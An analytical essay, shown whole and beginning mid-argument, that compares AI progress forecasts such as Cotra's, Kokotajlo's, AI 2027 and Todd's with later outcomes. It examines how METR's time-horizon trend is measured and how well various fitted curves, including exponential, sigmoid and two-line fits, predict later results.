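The corrected date is also uncertain, because it assumes a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, and published estimates of that gain range from 1.6-fold to far above tenfold. Transformative AI has not yet arrived, so when Alexander calls the 2050s implausible, he is comparing them with newer forecasts. Cotra's report gave arrival in 2030 a little under a 10% chance.

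Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a breakthrough could make estimates like Cotra's irrelevant. Alexander compares this with aviation, where nobody could build a working airplane in 1900 but many people could by 1920. Yudkowsky also argued that AI should arrive before Cotra's date in the 2050s, because either existing methods would work sooner or researchers would probably find a better method first.

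So far Yudkowsky looks right about the direction of the error and wrong about the reason. Alexander sees no replacement since 2020 of the kind Yudkowsky expected. The closest is the faster growth in time horizons from around 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering, and Alexander considers it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. Cotra's prediction that progress would follow measured compute has mostly held.

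Yudkowsky's other complaint was that 2052 fits the 30-year pattern of Platt's law. Alexander had at first seen the similar dates from Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys as support for the report, but then asked whether they had all adjusted their numbers for the same reason. The recalculated date, 2030, deserves some of the same suspicion because it also matches what many people in the field now expect. But Crox took the growth rates from Epoch AI's data, which left less room to steer the result.

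### "What 2026 Looks Like"

At a weekend workshop in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote a year-by-year story of AI up to 2026. The story has no model whose inputs could be corrected, so readers can only compare its claims with events. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who missed the publication date could mistake the story for a slightly garbled history.

Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, checked the claims and found the technical ones mostly correct. Kokotajlo had expected text predictors to become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves as they reason, then agents and teams of agents. In the story, the largest training run of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and AI companies were earning enough by 2023 to pay for training runs of more than $100 million.

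The social and political claims were much less accurate. Kokotajlo expected a surge of AI propaganda and chatbots that change people's political views. He also expected the internet to split into separate ideological versions, including one for Christians, and censorship and personalized feeds to sort people into bubbles. He has since said that the propaganda was milder than expected and that the claim about persuasion was probably just wrong.

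Nardo's explanation is that Kokotajlo took straight lines on logarithmic graphs seriously even when they implied things that sounded like science fiction. There is no such line for how voters or governments will react. This supports log-linear extrapolation of AI capability, and gives a reason to distrust forecasters who are just as confident about other subjects.

The contrast is not quite so clear, though. Nardo counts revenue as a technical success, along with the claim that chatbots would talk about their feelings and companies would control what they say, which is at least partly social. The technical successes are also closely related and amount to perhaps two or three good judgments. Anyone who believed in 2021 that larger language models would keep improving, and that people would use them as agents, would have gotten most of them right.

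### AI 2027

Kokotajlo published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025, this time with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project. It describes AI progress month by month, with coding fully automated early in 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, points out that the scenario describes its authors' most likely outcome, which comes earlier than their median forecast. If they were well calibrated, events should lag behind the scenario more often than not.

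Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, measured the lag with a "pace of progress". A pace of 0.5 means that a quantity moved half as fast as in the scenario. For example, OpenAI's valuation rose from $300 billion when they published the scenario to $500 billion by October 2025, about six months later. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion in June, after two or three months. The pace was therefore between a third and a half. Lifland later gave the figure as 44%.

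They grouped the predictions into categories and combined the results, which gave a pace of about 65%. Without the grouping, the predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they consider this a worse measure. In July 2026 they added a note that newer data pointed to about 75%. So the method of averaging makes as much difference as the five months of new data. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the metrics and the method. It also drops some of the older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the apparent speed-up may come from grading a different set of predictions.

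The clearest miss was one of those scores. The scenario predicted that the top score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. The scenario underestimated revenue, predicting an annual rate of $18 billion when OpenAI's was about $20 billion.

The time horizon is harder to grade because the original graph contained an error. The horizon at 80% success was moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace when measured against the curve Lifland and Kokotajlo had intended to draw, and at 0.66 times when measured against the curve they published. The first number is the better test of their model, but 0.66 is a fairer grade for the forecast as published, because readers in 2025 had only the published curve.

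The scenario's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research did worst. In a discussion on the newsletter Second Thoughts, its author took the grading to mean that this speed-up was only 17% of the predicted figure. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that they had overestimated the starting point but that the slope was about right. In a hypothetical case, forecasters might think AI already multiplies research speed by 1.10 and expect it to reach 1.22 in a year, when it actually starts at 1.00 and rises to 1.12. The increase of 0.12 matches the prediction, but measured from the assumed starting point it is only 0.02, or 17% of the expected increase. A pace below 1 can therefore result from a wrong starting value, a wrong rate of growth or both.

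The scenario probably also assumed too much growth in the size of training runs, an important input. As of February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed, though they were very uncertain, that no leading company had done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released a year earlier. If they were right, time horizons stayed close to the intended curve without that growth, so the match doesn't confirm the scenario's explanation of why time horizons would rise.

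If the pace stays constant, it also implies a new date for superintelligence, which the scenario reaches about 2.7 years after April 2025. At 65% of the scenario's speed, superintelligence would take 4.2 years and arrive in mid-2029. At 75%, it would take 3.6 years and arrive around the end of 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected compute and staff to grow more slowly in later years, so in February they changed the date for the 65% pace to mid-2030.

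Political forecasts again proved less accurate than technological ones. In the scenario, China merges its AI projects and concentrates its compute by mid-2026, but Nardo notes that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Until the late summer of 2026, events were behind *AI 2027* on most of what its authors measured. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised their view of the most important measure, how much AI speeds up research. It reports an estimate by METR, the organization that measures time horizons, that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone (2^0.8 is about 1.74), which would put reality five months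 ahead of the scenario.

The public evidence for this is thin. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative before the public version was released, and much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, the estimate surprised people who were already known for expecting very fast progress. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4% even in their most aggressive model.

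Their dates have moved back and forth accordingly. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind the scenario had. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for that milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland was glad to have trusted a personal estimate of 2030 for superhuman coding over the old model's December 2028. By November all of them thought a superhuman AI researcher, a more demanding milestone, would probably arrive in 2027, which shows that a grade given to a forecast before it resolves can go out of date within months.

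### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Cotra's newer forecasts cover only a year, so they can be checked much sooner. On January 14, 2026, after reviewing the forecasts for 2025, Cotra published new ones for the end of 2026. The 2025 forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark and far too low on revenue. Cotra calls this the reverse of the usual view, which is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate practical use.

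Cotra's median forecast for the longest time horizon at 50% success was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. Cotra also predicted that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169, because the record score was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. This linear extrapolation suits an index that has risen steadily, and it seems to be doing well. The AI Futures Project put the index at 161 in August, rising by 15 points a year, and at that rate it would reach about 167 at the end of December.

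The forecast for time horizons held up for only a few weeks. In February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, up from just under 5 for Opus 4.5 two and a half months earlier. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), Cotra guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Cotra, who by then worked at METR, didn't take the 12 hours literally, because the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra found it more persuasive that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks, each of which METR estimates would take a person more than eight hours. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months.

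METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. On new, harder tasks with answers METR can check, public models reached up to 27 hours. The table shows the doubling time each figure implies, starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

| | Time horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| January forecast, 20th percentile | 15 hours | 7.9 months |
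| January forecast, median | 24 hours | 5.6 months |
| January forecast, 80th percentile | 40 hours | 4.3 months |
| Revised forecast | over 100 hours | under 3 months |
| METR in November | up to 27 hours | 4.8 months |

On these numbers, Cotra's January forecast was good and the revision was too high. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 27 hours to about 35 in six more weeks, which is still within Cotra's original range. To reach 100 hours by December 31, it would have to double about every three weeks.

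However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to the revision. In January Cotra was predicting the longest horizon that METR would report, and knew that METR was writing new tasks. The figure of over 100 hours was for tasks like those in the old set, on which the newest models had already succeeded too often for precise measurement. The two sets of tasks may give different horizons for the same model. Doubling every 3.6 months from Opus 4.5's 4 hours and 49 minutes would give nearly 49 hours by November, so either the new tasks give shorter horizons or METR's doubling time applies to a different part of the trend.

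Measurement error could also explain some of the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. The doubling times hardly changed, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. If both adjustments applied to the new tasks at their upper limits, 27 hours would become about 91. The November figure comes close to 100 hours only under the most favorable assumptions, so the revision was probably too high even on Cotra's own terms.

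The January forecast now looks sound, and the reaction to Opus 4.6 looks too strong. Some respondents to the 2025 survey similarly raised their FrontierMath forecasts too far after o3. An experienced forecaster who started from a log-linear trend did better by staying close to it than by following the latest result.

Cotra's forecast for mathematics, by contrast, looks too low. In January Cotra was about 80% sure that by December AI would still be unable to write, from scratch, a paper fit for a leading mathematics or theoretical computer science journal. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October, though solving a problem isn't quite the same as writing a publishable paper alone.

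### Todd's comparison

Todd, who writes about AI and careers, compared forecasts with about 18 months of AI progress, up to October 2026. The forecasts came from superforecasters, AI researchers, the public, the heads of AI companies and Todd. By Todd's account, almost everyone expected too little. Superforecasters and the public did worst, experts did somewhat better, and those who expected too much were mostly company leaders. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months took six to 18 months.

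Todd's March 2025 article described where existing trends would lead by the end of 2026. About three of its six or seven rough estimates were on track, and the rest had progress happening too slowly. Todd then joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel and made formal forecasts with ranges. By Todd's count, three results fell inside the ranges and two were well above them.

Todd's two misses were both forecasts of benchmark scores. Todd expected AI to solve 32% of FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but the score had reached 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, Todd expected 23% by the end of 2026 and reports a score of 53% at the end of 2025. The institute gives 33% for GPT-5.2 on the hard problems, so it and Todd probably counted different things, but the forecast was too low by either count. Most people on the panel expected the time horizon at 80% success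 to be about 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd expected 6 hours, and that forecast seems to be on track.

Todd explained the misses, which forecasters rarely do. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was reasonable given the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued. This error resembles trend damping more than anchoring on current abilities.

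The other mistake was a form of linear thinking. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is about as large as one from 10% to 20%, and had tended to treat it like a rise from 10% to 12%. In log-odds, the first rise is 0.71 units, the second 0.81 and the third only 0.20. Todd reports correcting both mistakes by the end of 2025 and doing better afterward. This is one person's recollection, but it is about the most direct evidence there is that a well-informed AI forecaster made the error described in the laboratory experiments.

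Mathematics again produced the largest misses. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem was about 2054. That was four years later than in the 2023 survey, although models had improved a lot in between. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%, partly in the belief that solving problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, is very different from having new ideas. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted such a result, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

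Todd's headline is stronger than this evidence supports. Cotra's benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high, as were most forecasts for SWE-bench Verified that year, and none of these forecasters ran AI companies. Todd also agrees that most forecasters were right to expect little effect on growth and employment so far. All the comparisons come from one period, in which progress was faster than its long-run average. Forecasts of a return to that average were bound to look too low, but would have looked accurate if the faster trend had ended in 2025.

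### Which forecasts people remember

A different choice of forecasts gives nearly the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks a dozen of the loudest public predictions. By August 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as correct, that AI would win gold at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. The four misses all came from well-known people who expected too much too soon:

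- Geoffrey Hinton, on AI replacing radiologists
- Dario Amodei, on AI writing 90% of code
- Elon Musk, on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman, on agents joining the workforce in 2025

The difference is partly explained by the fact that each of these predictions gives a deadline. An event that comes years before its deadline still counts as a success, so the Ledger can almost never show that someone expected too little. It also gives the same grade to a prediction that came true a few months late and one that was wrong by a decade. Todd compared predicted numbers with actual ones, which can reveal errors in both directions.

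*2025 in AI predictions* covers a wider range of forecasts, including some that few people would otherwise remember. In 2023, for instance, Jessica Taylor considered a puzzle that asks for a 20-word sequence with exact numbers of repeated words. Taylor thought language models might well solve that particular puzzle by 2025 but would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. Taylor later graded the prediction as false, having underestimated the progress from reasoning models.

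Luck alone can produce an impressive record if enough people make predictions. Suppose 100 people each publish ten claims, each with an even chance of coming true. The chance of getting at least nine right is 11 in 1,024, so on average about one of the 100 will do it, and that person's predictions are the ones that get shared later. Nobody has counted how many scenarios for 2026 people wrote in 2021.

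Luck is a poor explanation in Kokotajlo's case, because his second scenario, *AI 2027*, had a large audience from the day it appeared and its technical side has held up fairly well. A forecast that people follow before the outcome is much better evidence than one they rediscover afterward. Even so, the boldest version gets the attention, and few people who argue about the scenario mention that its supporting research included a much slower forecast. The group FutureSearch, which helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did, according to a text that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

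Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 can also be checked within months. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance at about 6%, using its own more precise definition, and said it would have been better if Anthropic had also made intermediate predictions. Without them, outsiders have little to check before the deadline, and a company that misses it can still dispute what "powerful" meant.

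## Tests of fitted trend lines

Cotra, the AI Futures Project and the traders on Manifold all used METR's time horizons, which have become the main evidence that AI capability grows exponentially. A straight line is easy to fit to these measurements on a logarithmic scale, but it is harder to tell how much the line depends on the choice of tasks and dates, and whether it predicts later measurements better than other curves do.

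### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has a clear result that a program can check. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. These people start without background on the task, like a new freelancer, so someone who already knew the project would probably need less time.

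METR then has an AI model attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × log₂(h / t).

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the time horizon. If h is two hours and b is 0.6, the model succeeds on 77% of 30-minute tasks, 65% of one-hour tasks, 35% of four-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80% success is about 24 minutes.

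A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR excludes work that people could easily split up, so solving 1,000 one-hour problems still counts as a one-hour task.

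### From seven months to 3.6

Kwa, West and colleagues at METR introduced the time-horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). They estimated a horizon of around 50 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the month before. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line.

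In January 2026 METR expanded its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling times for the old and new task sets.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
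| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For the earliest models, METR had to use the old estimates in both columns.

The often-quoted drop in doubling time from seven months to about four compares the top left figure with the 131 days in the middle row. Leaving out the models from before 2023 shortens it by 31 days, and changing the tasks shortens it by another 34. The new tasks made the line steeper because they lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

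Starting the trend in 2024 gives a still faster rate, partly because the trend then begins with GPT-4o and leaves out a flat stretch just before it. On the old tasks, GPT-4o had a horizon of 9.2 minutes, compared with 8.5 minutes for the version of GPT-4 released six months earlier, in November 2023. The choice of start date greatly affects forecasts. In three years, a horizon of one hour would grow to about 48 hours if it doubled every 196 days, 330 hours if every 131 days, and 5,000 hours if every 89 days.

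The latest estimate by Kinniment and colleagues, from November 2026, is 3.6 months (about 110 days). This is between METR's two January figures for recent models, so it isn't clear that progress sped up again during 2026.

But some of the earlier acceleration was probably real. In August 2025, before METR changed its tasks, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to then.

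The methods can give very different forecasts. Suppose a forecaster in March 2025 starts from METR's revised estimate of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon and predicts the horizon 20 months later. GPT-2's horizon in February 2019 was close to zero, so a straight line from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet rises by about an hour in six years.

| Method | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
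| Straight line from near zero in 2019 | 1.3 hours |
| Straight line from GPT-4o in May 2024 | about 3 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 7 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 25 hours |
| Highest horizon METR reported | 27 hours |

The fourth forecast is almost exactly right, but the forecaster couldn't have made it in March 2025, because METR didn't publish that doubling time until the following January. The best forecast from the trend published by then was about a quarter of the reported figure, which was still much closer than either straight-line forecast.

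The 27-hour result comes from new, harder tasks, so it isn't quite comparable with the forecasts. METR had warned in May 2026 that its earlier tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Those tasks are still enough to reject the first straight line, because even the bottom of METR's revised range for GPT-5, released in August 2025, is 1.95 hours, well above 1.3. They also suggest that a doubling time of seven months was too slow. After correcting a mistake in its analysis in March 2026, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, although the range of 5.3 to 66 hours includes the seven hours forecast for November. The earlier tasks can't show whether the true figure is now closer to 25 hours or 50.

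### A back-test of eight curves

A curve can fit past data very well and still predict badly. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) therefore tested several curves on later data. It used four measures of capability:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's time horizon at 50% success
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a machine learning benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools

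The first of the eight curves was a single straight line. The second used two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, and the third allowed one line to change slope at some date. The other five bent upward by different amounts. The most extreme was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. On a log scale of the time horizon, an upward bend means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

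Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the later data, then added the next model to the data and repeated. For time horizons, the first fit used models up to January 2024. The main score was the average size of the error over the six months after each cutoff. This expanding window roughly matches what a forecaster does when updating after each new model comes out.

The two separate lines predicted best on the first three measures. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved about two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that companies had not directed reinforcement learning at work with such tight limits. But it also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration.

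These results complicate the claim that forecasters go wrong because they think linearly. The single line fitted to the logarithm of the time horizon assumes exponential growth, yet it predicted too little progress once reasoning models appeared. Someone who understood compounding but assumed a constant growth rate would have made the same mistake, as Todd partly did in early 2025.

Nobody could have used the winning method to predict the jump, because it fits a second line to reasoning models, and OpenAI didn't release its first one until September 2024. The result supports a more modest rule, that forecasters should fit a separate line to a new kind of model as soon as there are a few of them.

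Even with this rule, the growth rate remains uncertain. On each of the three measures, several of the curves that bend upward did almost as well as the two lines. The curves and lines are similar over six months but far apart over three years, by which time the hyperbola may have reached infinity. The three measures also consist mainly of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can easily apply reinforcement learning. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

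None of the eight curves levels off at a ceiling, so the test never compared steady growth with an S-curve. Two of the curves could have shown a slowdown, but in both the second line was no flatter than the first.

### Whether growth is about to level off

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up and begins to slow down, was June 6, 2025. METR had also fitted a sigmoid but found an inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues concluded that the data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth.

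Ge and colleagues' sigmoid fitted the 15 models much better than METR's exponential curve did, with typical errors of about 5 minutes compared with 18. But they measured the errors in minutes, while METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the time horizons. In minutes, a 30-minute miss on the newest model counts heavily, and a tenfold miss on a model with a horizon of a few seconds hardly counts. On a logarithmic scale, the second miss is far worse. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested their sigmoid only on the data they had used to fit it.

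Later measurements provide a better test. A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 109 minutes for Grok 4, released in July, so the fitted curve's ceiling must be about 200 minutes.

METR had already published an estimate of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December, but the paper's 15 models didn't include it. The estimate's range started at 110 minutes, so it didn't rule out the ceiling. METR published its first estimate for Opus 4.6 on February 20, eleven days after the date on the paper. METR corrected the range for that estimate in March, and even the bottom of the corrected range, 5.3 hours, is more than one and a half times the ceiling.

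Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, in which a base ability and a reasoning ability multiply each other:

time horizon = g₁ × base × (1 + g₂ × reasoning).

Each ability follows its own sigmoid, and g₁ and g₂ set how much each contributes. The fitted inflection points are November 2024 for the base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then flattens. Doubling every seven months from one hour in March 2025 gives roughly five hours by July 2026. Since reasoning can at most double after its inflection point, the model's ceiling is probably around ten hours. METR's later estimates of 12 and 27 hours are both higher, though the range for the 12-hour estimate extends well below ten hours and the 27-hour estimate comes from different tasks.

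The idea behind this model has held up better than its numbers. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several sigmoids, each starting later than the last, can look exponential for a long time before it levels off. In the simplest case, with three equally steep sigmoids, the logarithm of the product grows at a rate of about 3, then 2, 1 and 0 as each sigmoid approaches its ceiling. Growth can continue at the same pace only if new sigmoids keep appearing, which in AI would mean new methods as important as reasoning. Epoch AI's finding that the recent speed-up came with reasoning models fits this view quite well. The model gives a reason to expect an eventual slowdown but no way to date it, because nobody knows when the next such method will arrive.

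METR doesn't forecast with a sigmoid either, because small differences in the early data can produce wildly different ceilings.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten), Scott Alexander argues more broadly against predicting an imminent plateau. He agrees that every exponential eventually levels off, but points out that this needn't happen when someone is analyzing it. The United Nations has repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates were about to stabilize, but they kept falling. Energy forecasters have predicted year after year that the growth of solar power would level off, but it didn't. Alexander adds Ge and colleagues' sigmoid to these examples.

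In all of these cases, people predicted a slowdown too early, so the cases can't show how often such predictions are right. Alexander's counterexample is the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometers an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation.

The best way to date a slowdown, in Alexander's view, is to understand what causes the growth. For a forecaster who doesn't, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, by which a process will on average continue for about as long as it has already lasted. In one common version of the rule, a trend that has lasted T years has a

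T / (T + s)

chance of lasting at least s more. Counting from 2019, AI progress had lasted seven years, so it had a 50% chance of lasting another seven and a 22% chance of ending within two.

The answer depends heavily on what counts as the trend. If the trend began with the first reasoning model in September 2024, it is a little over two years old, and the same formula gives it a 47% chance of ending within two years. Epoch AI's back-test supports treating reasoning models as a separate trend, so Lindy's law supports expecting fast progress less strongly than it does in Alexander's calculation. It is still a reason to doubt anyone who claims to know that a slowdown will begin this year.

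Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued in September 2025 that people were again failing to understand exponential growth. He extrapolated the trend and predicted that models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. He expected slightly faster growth than a doubling every seven months, which would have raised GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to about six and a half hours. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February at 50% success, but the record at 80% success was still only a little over three hours in May, so whether the prediction came true depends on the success rate required.

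Schrittwieser also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries by the end of 2026, and that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027. Neither deadline has passed, and there is no agreed test for either prediction.

Others had expected more than the trend implied. According to ryan_greenblatt, there were reasonably compelling arguments in early 2025 that a large increase in reinforcement learning could bring the time horizon to eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached just over two hours. This reasoning from growing inputs resembles a scaling argument, and it did worse than extending the trend line. Models reached eight hours about six months later, though, so the argument may have been right about the cause even though the increase took longer than predicted.

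### What measurement error does to the trend

The range for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. A single new estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether the trend has changed. The ranges are widest for the newest models because METR has few tasks hard enough for them. In the January update, people had completed timed attempts at only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR estimated the times for the rest.

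Timing more people would be slow and expensive. Having four people attempt each of 50 forty-hour tasks would require 8,000 hours of skilled work, and some of the attempts would fail.

Errors in the human times affect the growth rate less than the horizons. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also double, but the slope of the line on a logarithmic graph would stay the same. In ErnestScribbler's November 2026 check, doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' ranges by 14%.

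An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. This could happen if METR gave the harder tasks to more capable people, a possibility that ErnestScribbler mentions and the public data can't rule out. Suppose the people timed on the eight-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those timed on the four-minute tasks. The second group would have taken 16 hours on the long tasks. The two lengths would then be 7.9 doublings apart instead of 6.9, so the true doubling time would be about 13% shorter than the measured one, and METR would have underestimated progress.

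Equal multiples of human time may not be equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 26 AI systems on its 228 tasks. Instead of assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time, they fitted a flexible curve. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rose again. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

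This flat stretch also makes the horizons of some older models unstable. For example, a model that succeeds on 52% of 2-minute tasks and 48% of 30-minute tasks, with success falling steadily in between on a logarithmic scale of task length, would have a horizon of about 8 minutes. If its success rate rose by three percentage points at every task length, its horizon would exceed 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's new estimates changed most for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and a few fell outside METR's original ranges.

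Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score for each system without converting it into human time, and on a suitable scale these scores almost exactly matched METR's published trend. The straight line may therefore be a good record of ability, even where the label in hours is misleading. But they see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with human time on longer tasks. If difficulty stayed flat between 30 and 100 hours, for instance, progress would appear to accelerate suddenly.

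METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended its tests to areas such as self-driving and computer use, often with less reliable data than for software, and got mixed results. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. On questions about videos, the time a task takes a person was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. Nguyen and Fithian report that Mertens and colleagues found the same in 2026 for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon means little for such work, because a model may fail short tasks and complete long ones.

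The November update added some tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The 27-hour figure doesn't include these results because it applies only to tasks whose answers METR can check.

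People often take the trend to mean more than this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says researchers, engineers and businesspeople share it to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. METR says that an eight-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate every job, since most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and goals that a program can't score. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on AI companies' own internal work are far shorter.

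### Why the trend is not a scaling argument

METR's trend relates time horizons to release dates and doesn't include compute, so even if the trend continues, that doesn't show that a forecaster could have derived the same horizons from compute.

To test a scaling argument directly, researchers need a compute estimate and a time horizon for the same systems. An August 2026 audit of 62 AI systems found both for only seven. That would be too few even if the data were otherwise ideal. Researchers would have to estimate at least two numbers, one for the effect of compute and one for improvements in methods over time. These are hard to separate because newer models have generally also used more compute.

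Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year while time horizons double every 131 days, or grow 6.9-fold a year. A researcher could describe this as

time horizon ∝ compute^1.2,

because 5^1.2 is about 6.9. Another researcher could leave out compute and say that horizons grow 6.9-fold every year. Both formulas fit the past perfectly. If developers then stopped increasing training compute, the first would predict no further growth, while the second would predict another 6.9-fold increase in the following year. The model of Whitfill and colleagues, which also allows for better algorithms, would usually fall somewhere in between.

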